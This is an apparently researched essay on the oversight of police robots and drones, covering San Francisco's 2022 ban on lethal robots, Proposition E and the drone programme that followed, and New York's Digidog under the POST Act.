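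The board gave the policy final approval on December 13, with Matt Dorsey casting the only vote against, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2022). Breed had defended the earlier version but signed this one on December 22. A veto would have left the police with no approved policy. It might also have failed, because the ban had received eight votes, exactly the number needed to override a veto under the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Rules of Order* (2025).

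### Who changed position, and why

Supervisors Chan, Peskin, Gordon Mar, Myrna Melgar and Ahsha Safai voted for the lethal policy on November 29 and for the ban a week later. For Chan, Mar and Melgar, this was a smaller change than it looks, since they had first voted for Ronen's failed amendment. All five supporters of that amendment voted for the ban, and together with Walton, who had opposed the policy all along, they made a majority of six. Peskin and Safai brought the total to eight.

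Mar gave the clearest reason for switching. He was "increasingly uncomfortable" about the example San Francisco would give to cities elsewhere (Police Magazine, *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force*, 2022). Within a couple of months, Peskin had proposed a ban, accepted the police's replacement, rewritten it and proposed a ban again.

Opponents of the policy had their own explanations for the reversal. ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* argues that many supervisors heard from the community between the votes, and that those already inclined toward a ban got the public support they needed. This explanation fits Chan, Mar and Melgar well. An opponent quoted in San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD's killer robots are off the table for now* was less sure that everyone had been persuaded. The opponent thought some supervisors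 believed that killing by robot was always wrong, while others may just have noticed how many people objected and decided that the wording needed more work. The decision to send the question back to committee suggests that the board included both groups.

The ban probably depended on public protest as well as procedure. Six committee meetings and a long debate had ended with the board allowing lethal robots. Supervisors already knew that the policy was controversial, because Mission Local had reported on it before the first vote, and the Rutherford Institute's *San Francisco Police Department's Proposed Use of Equipment Policy* (2022), a letter of objection from a civil liberties group in Virginia, reached the board on the day of that vote. The main change in the following week was that more people objected. They could object in time only because the charter required a second vote. If one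 vote had been enough, the protesters would have been asking the board to repeal a policy it had just adopted, which is usually much harder.

### The police case and its critics

In the San Francisco Police Department's statement after the first vote, Chief William Scott called robots a "last resort option" at a time when "unthinkable mass violence is becoming more commonplace". The police cited the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, among others. The ACLU of Northern California responds that questioning made clear that a lethal robot "would not have been a safe or effective response" there. This seems right, because the gunman fired into a concert crowd from high up in a hotel for about ten minutes, and officers could hardly have loaded a bomb onto a robot and driven it to his door in that time. The police argument is stronger for a gunman who is holding out after an attack, as in Dallas,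 although police then have to show that he is still an imminent threat.

The department also said it had no plans to fit its robots with "any type of firearm". In extreme circumstances, it said, a robot could carry an explosive charge to breach a structure with a violent or armed person inside, and the blast would "incapacitate or disorient" that person. The Dallas robot also used an explosive rather than a gun. The assurance about guns appeared only in a news release, and the sentence the board approved on November 29 did not limit the kind of weapon. Fitting a gun might have needed a separate vote, since AB 481 lists weaponized vehicles as a separate category, but the board would already have accepted the principle that robots could use deadly force by approving the policy.

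Mandelman defended the policy by pointing out that the department had owned robots since 2010 and had never used one to kill, Government Fleet reported. A police spokesman told Mission Local that the department had no "specific plan in place" for doing so because the need would be rare. These points were meant to reassure people, and they do suggest that police were not eager to use lethal robots. They also weaken the case for allowing them. If the city had gone 12 years without needing a lethal robot, a ban would take little away from police, and without a plan, officers would have to improvise with explosives.

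The disagreement was partly about how police end up using a power they say they will almost never use. The ACLU of Northern California argues that debates about military equipment focus on the worst imaginable case, while police mostly use the equipment for things like serving warrants, often against Black and Brown people. San Francisco's policy lists executing a warrant among the permitted uses of robots, but the sentence on deadly force set its own conditions, which a warrant alone would not have met. The ACLU's point is a good reason to watch how police interpret "imminent", but it does not show that they would have ignored the word.

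### The opponents' case and the replies

Tifanei Moyer, a civil rights lawyer, told Mission Local that the city was debating whether police could use robots to "execute citizens without a trial, jury, or judge". This is a weak argument against robots in particular, because it applies equally to police shootings, which no judge approves beforehand. Officers would have controlled the robots and decided whether to kill, under the usual legal limits on deadly force.

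The ACLU argues in its guidance on police robots, also cited by Mission Local, that an operator sees less through a robot's cameras than an officer sees in person, which makes it more likely that police will use force "inappropriately and/or on the wrong targets". Supporters could reply, as in the Dallas debate, that an operator out of danger has more time to be careful. But an explosive makes limited vision more dangerous, because the blast can injure people whom the camera does not show, and the policy had no provision on checking for bystanders.

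Race was also part of the argument. An opponent quoted by KQED found it "really shocking" that the city was considering the policy two years after the country had recognized that police were using unjustified deadly force, disproportionately against Black and Brown people. Supporters and opponents accused each other of fearmongering.

The sharpest criticism of the reversal came from TogetherSF Action, a local advocacy group, whose *City Hall Digest* accused the supervisors of choosing "performance over progress" and neglecting the city's real crises. The group said the question had come up only because of a state law, and that nobody wanted to set a precedent for building "T-1000s", the killer machine from the *Terminator* films. It was right that the phrase "killer robots" misled many people, since the board was voting on old, remotely operated bomb robots, not machines that choose whom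 to kill. But the board's answer mattered even though state law had raised the question. Police departments all over California were writing policies under that law, AB 481, in the same year, so Mar had good reason to think that other cities might copy San Francisco's wording.

### The rule in force

The ban took effect on January 22, 2023. The San Francisco Police Commission's *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2023), a set of police slides for a commission meeting that February, reports 11 public hearings and more than 43 recommendations between May and December. It lists only two substantive changes, the ban on lethal robots and a rule on using a loudspeaker that can direct very loud sound at a crowd.

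The version of the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* on the department's website still includes the sentence "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." It follows a list of permitted uses: training, criminal apprehensions, critical incidents, emergencies, warrants and checks on suspicious devices. There is no exception for a mass shooting, and no official can waive the ban.

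The ban is narrower than Peskin's first proposal, which would have barred robots from using any force against a person. The difference could matter for explosives. In its statement after the first vote, the department classed a breaching charge as an intermediate force option, or as a higher level of force if it caused serious injury or death. A commander could therefore argue that a charge meant only to stun someone is not a "deadly force option", even though the department admitted that it might kill. Peskin's original wording would have left much less room for that argument. The policy also lists two disruptors, the shotgun-like attachments that Oakland argued over, among the breaching tools that police may use against barricaded suspects and active shooters. Unlike Oakland's policy, it does not specifically prohibit loading them with live rounds, although the general ban would forbid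 using them to kill.

The police can't drop the ban alone, because AB 481 requires the board's approval for any new use. A majority of supervisors could remove it by passing another ordinance, which would take two more readings. The policy covers equipment acquired before 2022, so the board would probably have to repeat the ban when it approved newer robots. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Use of Equipment Policy* (2023) says the board will evaluate the department's annual report and, "if determined necessary, may vote" on renewal, but AB 481 requires the board to make that decision every year.

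The Rules Committee does not appear to have returned to the robot question. The board had sent it a copy of the file, numbered 221242, on December 6 to allow a longer discussion. The committee later considered the sheriff's equipment in January and April 2023 (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Ordinance No. 077-23*, 2023) and police drones in September 2024 (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2024), but both had separate files. The board's rules give committee chairs "wide latitude on whether and when" to schedule a hearing, so a file can stay in committee without anyone voting to drop it. The police slides from February 2023 included a question about the department's current position on lethal robots, but no answer.

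## San Francisco after the vote: Proposition E and the growth of police drones

In March 2024, fifteen months after the supervisors banned lethal robots, San Francisco's voters loosened the city's main law on police surveillance. The police soon bought drones without the approval that state law requires, and by 2026 were flying them hundreds of times a month. The ban on lethal robots stayed in place, but police seldom use the ground robots it covers.

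### The 2019 surveillance ordinance

Chapter 19B of the San Francisco Administrative Code took effect in July 2019. Like the ACLU's model law, it required city departments to get the Board of Supervisors' approval before acquiring or using a surveillance technology. A department first wrote an impact report. The city's Committee on Information Technology then drafted a use policy, held a public hearing and made a recommendation to the board.

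Chapter 19B treated facial recognition more strictly, barring every city department from obtaining, keeping, accessing or using the technology or information from it. The exceptions are small. For example, a department may own a device with built-in facial recognition that it can't delete, as long as it doesn't use that feature. EFF (2024) calls the ban on police use "historic".

### What Proposition E changed

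Mayor London Breed sponsored Proposition E, which passed on March 5, 2024. The certified result was 54 percent in favor (120,529 votes to 102,288), according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E, Limit Police Department Administrative Task Time*. Police Magazine's *San Francisco Voters Approve Police Drones, LPR, and Looser Pursuit Rules* (2024) had reported nearly 62 percent in favor, based on the first returns.

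Proposition E removed the requirement that police get the board's approval before acquiring most surveillance technology. They may now acquire and use a technology as long as they send the board a policy within a year, and they may keep using it after that year unless the board passes an ordinance disapproving the policy. The mayor can veto such an ordinance, so supervisors who want to stop a technology that the mayor supports may need eight of the 11 votes.

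Proposition E sets separate rules for drones. Police can use them in vehicle pursuits and active criminal investigations. They must delete footage of public places within 30 days unless a captain or someone more senior decides that an open investigation needs it. The Board of Supervisors needs eight votes to change these terms before January 1, 2027.

Proposition E also exempted police drones from all of Chapter 19B, which includes the facial recognition ban. During the campaign, the ACLU of Northern California warned that the measure would allow "face-scanning drones" and attributed this reading to the city attorney. The ban still covers the department's other technology.

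Proposition E could not override state law, so police still needed the board's approval under AB 481 for drones and ground robots. The 2022 ordinance against lethal robots also stayed in force.

### The arguments over speed, staffing and crime

Breed argued that city rules kept officers from using cameras and drones in real time against shoplifting, car theft and break-ins. She also said Proposition E would cut duplicate paperwork and put more officers on the street. Supervisor Matt Dorsey, who had cast the only vote against the final policy banning lethal robots, cited "unprecedented police understaffing" and wanted San Francisco to have the same flexibility as other California counties. His comparison was fair, at least for drones, since Axios' *How San Francisco police use AI-powered drones* (2025) found that almost every major American metropolitan area had a police agency with drones.

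Supporters also had a point about delay. A police drone policy was going through the Chapter 19B process in the second half of 2023, but the department apparently still had no approved policy when the city voted. The draft (San Francisco Police Department, 2023) suggests that the slower process might have set narrower limits. It restricted drones to a list of uses that included street takeovers, high-risk search warrants, hostage negotiations and the arrest of armed or violent suspects. Proposition E's phrase, "active criminal investigations", covers far more, including the investigation of a stolen bicycle.

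The best practical argument for drones is that they can replace car chases. Four police commissioners who opposed Proposition E wrote that chases had killed or seriously injured many bystanders that year. A drone can follow a car without anyone speeding after it. *A look at SFPD's new drone program* (Melendez and Myers, 2026) describes an operator in the department's Real-Time Investigation Center tracking a reportedly stolen minivan for several blocks until the driver parked and undercover officers moved in. Even some critics accept this kind of benefit. Brian Hofer, who later resigned from Oakland's privacy commission over surveillance, called drones "the best de-escalation tool I've ever seen" in *Drones in SF, 1 Year Later* (Woods, 2025), though he thought San Francisco had bought them illegally.

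Evidence that the drones reduced crime across the city is much weaker. In August 2024 the City and County of San Francisco (2024) linked its new tools to a 35 percent fall in property crime and a 56 percent fall in car break-ins so far that year, compared with 2023. But the first six drones had been flying only since mid-May, and police credited them with three arrests. In KTVU's *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program* (2026), a police spokesman said that crime had fallen another 20 percent in 2026 and that drones had played a large part. But the department was also adding license-plate readers and cameras, and its figures don't separate the effect of each tool.

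Opponents objected to how much Proposition E removed at once. It reduced the reports officers write after using force, and the ACLU of Northern California argued that this would hide violence in a department that had used force on Black people 25 times as often as on white people in late 2022. A task force of the local bar association argued that police policy did not belong on the ballot. Drone supporters reply that voters had consented. This is a serious answer, since a direct vote is hardly less democratic than a vote of the board. But the result is weak evidence of what voters thought about drones in particular, because they had one yes-or-no choice on a package that also covered car chases, paperwork, public cameras and the Police Commission's powers.

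Ryan Kao, the department's director of crime strategies, told Woods that Proposition E was written to let police try surveillance technology and then find a balance. "We're figuring it out as we go," he said. Critics described the measure the same way and saw that as a reason to vote no.

### Six drones before the board's vote

The police department knew before the election that Proposition E would not exempt it from state law. On February 28, 2024, its policy manager, Asja Steeves, wrote to colleagues that "Prop. E does not supersede state law." The San Francisco Standard obtained the email, and the Washington Examiner's *SFPD in trouble over buying and using drones illegally* summarizes its reporting. Steeves evidently assumed that the department would have to seek approval under AB 481, but she suggested waiting until after the election to begin the process, to stay out of "the political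 fray".

The San Francisco Police Department acquired six drones on May 1, according to *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones* (Tu, 2024). Fifteen days later, a police lieutenant issued the rules for flying them in *Department Drone Policy Unit Order Issued to Technical Services Unit (TSU) (24-01)* (San Francisco Police Department, 2024). Under these rules, drones could not carry weapons or be used as "a force option", and operators had to point cameras away from private areas. The limits were reasonable, but the department had set them itself and could change them without a public vote.

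The purchase came to light after Supervisor Dean Preston asked about an overdue report. According to 48 Hills' *SF cops haven't disclosed the latest in military gear*, Preston complained in May that the department had never filed its first annual equipment report under AB 481, which was due by January. Police posted the report on June 11. On July 15, answering further questions from Preston, they acknowledged the six drones.

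Breed and Chief William Scott then promoted the drones at a press conference on August 6, calling them a "game changer", Mission Local (2024) reported. The six drones had cost $35,054, and police planned to buy 22 more. Scott noted that the city had gone 24 years without police aircraft. He also insisted that the department was following state law, and cited a drone ordinance pending before the board.

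Scott's answer doesn't work, because AB 481 requires approval before a department acquires equipment. The voters couldn't have given that approval either, because the law leaves the decision to the elected body that oversees the department. The California Department of Justice notes that AB 481 overrides any conflicting provision in a city's charter. Police might have invoked the law's exception for "general equipment", but they treated the drones as covered when they submitted a drone policy under AB 481.

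On September 17 and again on September 24, the board voted 9–2 to approve the drone ordinance (File No. 240636). Hillary Ronen and Shamann Walton voted no both times, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024). Preston, whose questions had exposed the purchase, voted yes.

In the ordinance, the supervisors avoided the question of whether the police had broken the law. AB 481 requires a finding about past use, but they instead found that the new policy contained all the required elements. They may have reasoned that the earlier flights could not have violated an approved policy because none existed, but the critics' complaint was that the police had flown drones without one.

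The drone ordinance included no clause approving the earlier flights retroactively, although DroneXL (2024) had reported that police wanted retroactive approval. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2024) did pass such a clause the same day for police use of privately owned cameras, declaring that any use since February 6 that fit the policy "shall be deemed authorized". Even with a similar clause for drones, the board probably could not have excused a breach of state law.

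No court or official appears to have penalized the department. John Lindsay-Poland of the American Friends Service Committee warned supervisors that the early flights could endanger prosecutions that relied on drone evidence, but there is no sign that a judge excluded any. The state's only official response was the California Department of Justice's guidance on AB 481, issued on October 10, 2024. It went to every police agency in California, didn't mention San Francisco and imposed no penalty. EFF welcomed the guidance but said the rules are "far less effective" without a way to hold police to them. Because it bought the drones early, the department was able to fly them for more than four months before the board approved them, though it also received some bad publicity.

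### What the police report about themselves

AB 481 relies heavily on annual reports. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 17 ground robots, the same number as in 2022. Officers used them outside training only seven times in 2025. Each time, they used a throwable robot to look for suspects during a tactical operation or search warrant, and nobody was hurt. The larger robots, including the kind that the lethal-force debate was mostly about, were used only for training. The department reported maintenance costs of $1,445 for the year and planned to buy no more robots unless one broke.

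The drone program was much larger. The department had 98 drones of seven models and deployed them about 1,122 times from January to August 2025. A private police foundation paid for the drones, which cost $5,277,107, with a gift that the board had approved. In 2024 the department had expected its planned fleet of 28 to cost about $190,000 a year to run.

In 2022, the department's robots drew protesters to City Hall. By its own account, the department received no complaints about its robots or drones in 2025, and its audits found no violations. The only open investigations in its annual report concerned pepper balls and foam batons. Police held two community meetings about the report in February 2026, one online and one at a police station. Nobody gave feedback at either meeting, according to the police slides, San Francisco Police Department's *AB 481 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

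The lack of complaints is modest evidence, since people can't easily complain about a drone they never noticed. The report also has gaps. AB 481 requires data for a full calendar year, but the drone figures stop in August, even though police posted the report the following January. The $1,445 listed for ground robots leaves out officers' time and training, which the law requires departments to include. One entry states that officers did not use submachine guns "in 2024", wording apparently left over from the previous year's report.

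Four months is a big omission for a program growing this fast. Lipton and Hussain (2026) argue in *EFF to San Francisco Police* that the program has outgrown its written policy. The flight figures support at least their claim that it has grown. Morris (2026) gives a flight count for the start of 2026 in *SF drone surveillance*, and AH Datalytics' *San Francisco Police Department, CA* totals the city's published flight logs.

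| Period | Flights or deployments | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 350 | Lipton and Hussain |
| January–August 2025 | About 1,122 | San Francisco Police Department |
| January–February 2026 | 1,391 | Morris |
| January–May 2026 | More than 3,500 | Lipton and Hussain |
| May 16, 2024–June 30, 2026 | 7,481 | AH Datalytics |

Subtracting the other periods from the total leaves roughly 2,500 flights for the last four months of 2025 and June 2026. If June was like the months before it, the annual report omitted more flights than it included. This is an estimate, because one deployment can involve more than one flight. Training accounted for some of the growth, with 274 training flights in January 2026 alone, according to Melendez and Myers. They found that operational flights were concentrated in the Mission, South of Market and the Tenderloin, and that stolen vehicles were the most common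 reason for them.

The public flight logs are more current than the annual report, but they have become less informative about why police fly. Officers originally described the reasons in their own words, which let Gazetteer SF find drone flights at large gatherings labeled "command authorized special event". In September 2025 the San Francisco Police Department replaced those descriptions with four categories: criminal investigation, training or test, major or critical incident, and fire or mutual aid. The department says the change makes the data more systematic, but "criminal investigation" now includes searches for missing people, a well-being check and an 18-minute flight over a protest in Chinatown in April 2026. The protest can be identified from a separate column that gives the type of event, but that column is blank for more than a quarter of all flights. *Police Drone Data Reveals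 Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns* (Bultman, 2026) also reports vague and missing data in the flight records.

San Francisco still reports more than many California agencies do. For *California law enforcement agency compliance with AB 481*, Lindsay-Poland and Tu (2026) checked the websites of all 58 county sheriffs and the 50 largest city police departments. Only seven sheriffs and 16 police departments had posted both a policy and every annual report since 2022. The 16 included Oakland but not San Francisco. Twelve agencies had no usage report online, and the "vast majority" of agencies left out something the law requires. The reviewers are campaigners, and their count is slightly off, since a footnote names nine sheriffs with complete postings instead of seven. Some departments may also have sent their councils reports that they didn't post, but AB 481 requires them to post the reports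 too, and anyone can check whether they have.

### The board's renewal

On June 30, 2026, the supervisors approved the 2025 report 11–0 and authorized "the continued use of the equipment as described" in it. Walton, who had opposed both the lethal-robot policy and the drone ordinance, voted yes. The copy published by the San Francisco Police Commission shows that the board acted by resolution. Opponents therefore did not get the week between readings that had helped them in 2022, though there is little sign that anyone would have used it.

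The resolution's wording soon mattered because the report listed "patrol" as a use of drones, and the policy the board approved in 2024 did not include patrol among its permitted uses. In September 2026 the public defender, the ACLU of Northern California, EFF and 12 other groups argued that police had expanded their use of drones without permission. Their letter, the San Francisco Public Defender's Office's *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026), said that AB 481 requires an ordinance before police use equipment in a new way, so a resolution passed afterward could not make the flights lawful.

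The legal point seems right, but the letter overstates the facts. It says the department's deployments "expressly included patrol or general surveillance", while the annual report mentions only patrol. "Patrol" could mean drones roaming in search of suspicious behavior, or helping patrol officers on calls they had already received. The logs fit the second reading better, since nearly 88 percent of flights have a case number. The board could have asked the police which they meant before approving the report.

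### General Order 10.12

In the letter, the groups mainly objected to a draft of Department General Order 10.12, a standing rule on drones for the whole police force. The draft would have let officers use drones "in any situation in which a member may be deployed", which sets almost no limit. The groups argued that when police send a drone to a reported crime, they have a reason to send it and a reason to withdraw it, but when they use one on patrol, they watch people first and look for a reason afterward. They pointed out that Chula Vista's police drone program bans general patrol and general surveillance. Culver City and Woodland also rule out routine or general patrol, so police can evidently run a drone program without such patrols.

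Police responded to the concern about protests by saying they were "not interested" in using drones to monitor people exercising their First Amendment rights. The groups answered that an intention does not limit what police may do later. The department's 2022 statement that it had no plans to put guns on robots did not limit its later actions either.

A data leak made such assurances less convincing. According to the letter, Wired reported in July 2026 that a sharing link had left live police drone video, including footage of people being detained, open to anyone for about six months. 48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (2026) reports that a police captain told the Police Commission the department had fixed the leak but didn't know whether anyone else had used the link. Weeks before the Wired story appeared, the board had renewed its approval based on a report that found no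 violations.

The commission put off its decision in early September. Steeves, who had written the 2024 email and was now the department's policy director, said the drone policy had already been through a public process at the board. Two commissioners appointed by the board wanted more community involvement. The commission's president, a mayoral appointee, agreed to wait and told police to answer the groups' concerns by the end of the month.

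On October 14 the commission passed an amended order 5–1 (Solinsky Duryea, *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest*, 2026). It bans "general surveillance" and requires a warrant when police use a drone specifically to look inside a home or an enclosed private yard. The warrant rule partly repeats existing law, since California's Supreme Court held in *People v. Cook* (1985), a case the groups had cited, that police needed a warrant to examine an enclosed backyard from an aircraft. But an officer is more likely to read a general order than a 1985 judgment. The order also allows drones for "public safety", a phrase a department could use to justify much of what the ban seems to forbid.

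The new order needs the board's approval, and the supervisors do not appear to have voted on it by early December 2026. Meanwhile the program is expanding. *New eyes in SoMa skies* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that operators already launch drones from rooftops around the city, and that police planned a drone-as-first-responder trial in South of Market for the fall. From January 1, 2027, the supervisors should be able to change Proposition E's drone rules by an ordinary majority, although the mayor could still veto it.

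## New York's robot dog, 2020 to 2026

San Francisco's police needed their elected board's approval for drones and bought them without it, but New York's police have never needed that kind of approval. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) leased a Spot robot, which it nicknamed Digidog, in 2020, gave it up under pressure in 2021 and bought two more in 2023. The City Council had no vote on any of these decisions. It had only a right to information, and until 2026 the police told the public very little about the robot.

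### What the POST Act requires

The council passed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act on June 18, 2020, and Mayor Bill de Blasio signed it on July 15. Campaigners had wanted such a law because police had "actively concealed" their use of advanced surveillance tools, according to *Above the Law* (2021), a report critical of the department. These tools included X-ray vans and Stingrays, which imitate cell towers to locate phones.

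The act requires police to publish an impact and use policy, which must cover ten topics but need not cover cost. The topics are the technology's capabilities, the rules for using it, data security, data retention, public access to the data, sharing with outside agencies, training, internal audits, health and safety, and any unequal effects on groups protected by the city's human rights law.

Police must post a draft policy for a new technology at least 90 days before they first use it. The public has 45 days to comment, and the police commissioner must then consider the comments and publish a final policy within another 45 days. If police improve an existing technology or use it in a new way, they need only publish an addendum, with no public comment. Police had until January 11, 2021, to post drafts for technologies they already had when the act took effect, and could keep using those technologies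 in the meantime.

Police therefore have to wait 90 days and hear from the public only if they classify a robot as a new technology. If they decide that an existing policy already covers it, they don't have to publish anything.

Nobody outside the department approves the policy in either case. The act requires a yearly audit by the Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD), part of the city's Department of Investigation, but the inspector general can only make recommendations. The first audit, *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report Assessing* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2022), compared the POST Act with similar laws elsewhere and found that New York was the only place reviewed that gave neither the community nor the legislature a part in choosing surveillance technology. Police also collect the public comments themselves and do not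 have to publish them, while other city agencies must put comments on their proposed rules into the public record.

The first round of comments shows how little this process could achieve. Police posted 36 draft policies on January 11, 2021, without a press release, and received 7,819 comments by February 25. They classed 95 percent as potential spam. They told the inspector general that the rest were identical messages from templates supplied by Amnesty International and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group. Three police lawyers reviewed the comments. Template letters are weak evidence of what residents think of a particular device, but few residents could have studied 36 policies in 45 days.

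### Which came first, the policy or the robot

Police signed their agreement with Boston Dynamics on September 23, 2020, ten weeks after the POST Act became law. The 12-month lease cost $7,850 a month, or $94,200 in total, according to Annese's *NYPD returns ‘scary’ robot dog to manufacturer after backlash*. The University of Michigan (2024) dates the robot's arrival to December 2020, which is probably too late. Engadget reported that the robot had been going to crime scenes and hostage situations since October. The lease was due to run through August 2021, according to Morris's (2021) *Bad dog! NYPD kennels its robotic K9 after backlash*, so it would have started around September 2020.

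NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2021), the final policy that covered Digidog, came out on April 11 of that year. It deals with cameras that let officers look into a dangerous place before entering, and lists handheld scopes and cameras that are mounted on remote-controlled robots, attached to poles, or thrown. One sentence mentions Digidog, as an example of a camera that also allows conversation. The policy does not mention that the robot walks or climbs stairs, and under health and safety, police wrote that they knew of no issues. Their summary of changes since the January draft does not mention Digidog, so the draft probably named it too.

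One of those changes did matter for the robot. Police deleted the draft's statement that these cameras do not use artificial intelligence or machine learning, after commenters pointed out that the industry has no standard definition of either term. Police could have defined the terms instead. The final policy contained no information about the robot's software, which automatically controls where the robot steps.

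The events therefore seem to have come in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 15, 2020 | The POST Act becomes law |
| September 23, 2020 | Police sign the lease |
| October 2020 | First reported use of the robot |
| January 11, 2021 | Draft policy |
| April 11, 2021 | Final policy |
| April 12, 2021 | Video from public housing appears on Twitter |
| April 22, 2021 | Police end the lease |

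Police, however, told the inspector general that they had issued the camera policy before they first deployed Digidog. This can't be true of the final policy if Engadget's dates are right. The Next Web also quotes a tweet by Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez criticizing spending on the robot, dated February 25, more than six weeks before the final policy. The police account could be true of the January draft, but only if it leaves out everything the robot did in 2020.

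The number of deployments is also uncertain. Police told the inspector general that they had deployed the robot three times in 2021. But Gizmodo reported that John Miller, the deputy commissioner for intelligence and counterterrorism, had counted six uses in the field by the time the lease ended. Miller may have included uses in 2020, or scenes where the robot only stood by.

Whether the early uses broke the law depends on whether Digidog counted as a new technology. If it did, police could not lawfully use it until April 11, 2021, 90 days after the draft. If it was just another robot with a camera, it belonged to a technology that police had owned for years, and they had met the January deadline. The inspector general later concluded that Digidog should have had its own policy before police used it in 2021. The department disagreed, and the act gave the inspector general no way to settle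 the matter.

### The cancellation in 2021

The video that made Digidog notorious appeared one day after police completed the POST Act's procedure. It showed the robot at a public housing building, where police had brought it to a domestic dispute that might have involved a gun. Police said the robot played no active part. Some critics nonetheless saw its use as typical of aggressive policing in poor neighborhoods, and others objected to the cost or the threat to civil liberties.

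Council Speaker Corey Johnson and Councilman Ben Kallos had meanwhile subpoenaed records about the robot. Police answered that they had terminated the contract on April 22, according to a New York Times report quoted by WGBH (2021). Through the subpoena, the council learned the robot's price, which the POST Act did not require police to disclose.

Kallos said that he and others had "put pressure on the city to adjust priorities". Police ended the lease ten days after the video appeared, so the video seems at least as important as the subpoena, though the subpoena may have helped. Miller complained that the robot had become a "target" in arguments over race and surveillance. De Blasio's office had also turned against the robot. His spokesman said he was "glad the Digidog was put down", and the office called it "creepy, alienating".

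Miller defended the robot by saying it kept officers out of harm's way and was cheaper and more advanced than the department's older robots. This was a reasonable case for having one. Police already used robots with cameras, and the new one recorded nothing, if the policy was accurate. But the policy had only one sentence on Digidog, so residents had little reason to trust such assurances. When they saw the robot walking through public housing, they had no published list of what it could do and no rule against arming it.

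The cancellation left police without the robot, but it happened almost entirely because of the outcry. The formal procedure had ended with police free to keep using the robot. No law or policy prevented them from getting another one later. The cancellation was de Blasio's executive decision, so the next mayor could reverse it.

### The return in 2023

Eric Adams, a former police officer, succeeded de Blasio in January 2022. On April 11, 2023, he announced in Times Square that "Digidog is out of the pound" (Fortune, 2023). Police Commissioner Keechant Sewell promised that the department would introduce its new devices in a way that was "transparent, consistent" and in collaboration with the public.

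Police had bought two robots this time for $750,000, about eight times the value of the old lease. The purchase records date from January 18, nearly three months before the announcement, but police had not posted a draft policy in the meantime. On the day of the press conference, they issued no addendum for Digidog, though they issued them for several other devices, including a launcher that sticks GPS trackers on cars and a Knightscope security robot that they later tried in the Times Square subway station. NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2023) still presented Digidog as a camera.

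A proper comment period would have delayed the police very little. If they had posted a draft on the day of the press conference, the 90 days would have ended on July 10, and the department's only reported deployment that year was in July. The fire department also used a Digidog after a parking garage collapsed in Manhattan on April 18, but the POST Act applies only to the police.

The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who can't afford a lawyer, complained to the inspector general in June 2023, arguing that the devices announced in April were new and that the public should have had a chance to comment on them. At a council hearing that December, police said that a surveillance technology can come in many models and types of equipment, and that the act does not require a separate policy and comment period "for each type of hardware".

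### The argument over grouping

Grouping means covering several technologies in one policy. Police told the inspector general in 2022 that it had helped them meet the 180-day deadline and spared officers from memorizing many repetitive policies. It can also avoid a 90-day wait each time police buy a new pole-mounted camera, a delay that would benefit nobody.

The wording of the act also gave them some support, because it defines surveillance technology by the information it handles, such as video, sound, location or heat. On that reading, a camera on a robot dog is much the same as a camera on a pole, because both send back pictures. The inspector general replied that the act refers to "a surveillance technology" in the singular. More persuasively, the office pointed out that police could otherwise add almost any device to an existing group and start using it immediately, which would leave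 the 90-day rule with little purpose.

In the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), the inspector general accepted that one policy could cover several technologies if they were "substantially similar in capability and manner of use" and the policy named each one. The office agreed with police that four of the five technologies under review needed only addenda: the security robot, the GPS launcher and two new phone applications. It thought only Digidog needed its own policy.

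Unlike a pole camera, which records what is in front of it, Digidog can climb a flight of stairs, open a door and move a bag to see what is behind it. The inspector general argued that this lets police collect information they otherwise could not get. This seems right, and it suggests that a law defining surveillance only by types of data would leave out much of what matters about a robot.

### What the inspector general found in 2024

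The May 2024 report compared the camera policy with the department's purchase records. In 2021 police leased the Spot Explorer, which Boston Dynamics advertised as its most basic package. In 2023 they bought the Spot Enterprise, which the company advertised as having better safety options, self-charging and unlimited use of Autowalk, its feature for following preset routes.

The new robots also came with equipment that the policy did not disclose in connection with Digidog:

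- Each robot had an arm more than three feet long with a camera in its gripper. It could lift about 24 pounds and drag 55, and could open doors and turn valves semi-autonomously.
- Each had a 360-degree camera that also measured heat.
- Police bought one laser scanner that builds a three-dimensional model of the robot's surroundings.
- They bought one sensor that detects hazardous gases. They had not yet used it when the report came out.

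Most of this equipment would be useful in a collapsed building or a standoff. The inspector general found that the public could not have known it existed, even though the act's first requirement is a description of a technology's capabilities. The inspector general did not find that police had used the equipment to spy on anyone.

The public policy did not match the rules given to officers. A page-and-a-half internal guide for the unit that ran Digidog banned surveillance, routine patrol, weapons and facial recognition. The public policy included the bans on patrol and facial recognition but not those on surveillance or weapons, so police had not told their critics about the rules most likely to reassure them. The December 2023 version of the public policy allowed only the Chief of Department, the highest-ranking uniformed officer, to authorize Digidog's use, but the internal guide did not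 mention this requirement.

Police also acknowledged that they had no written safeguards against misuse specific to Digidog. They relied on general rules about department equipment.

Police still stated that they knew of no safety issues, although the manufacturer's guide warned of broken bones, amputated fingers and death. It also advised staying at least two meters away from the robot and not using it in homes. Police had used it in a residential building in July 2023. The inspector general suggested that this might have gone against the manufacturer's instructions, and the guide's wording supports that. But Boston Dynamics has promoted Spot's search of a house in Hyannis, so the company evidently doesn't object to trained police using it in a home during a standoff. Failing to disclose the warnings is a stronger reason to criticize the police than using the robot there.

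The report goes too far when it treats the robot's thermal camera as a "biometric" technology and calls the department's denial of biometric measurement false. The act lists thermal and biometric information separately, and measuring heat does not by itself identify anyone.

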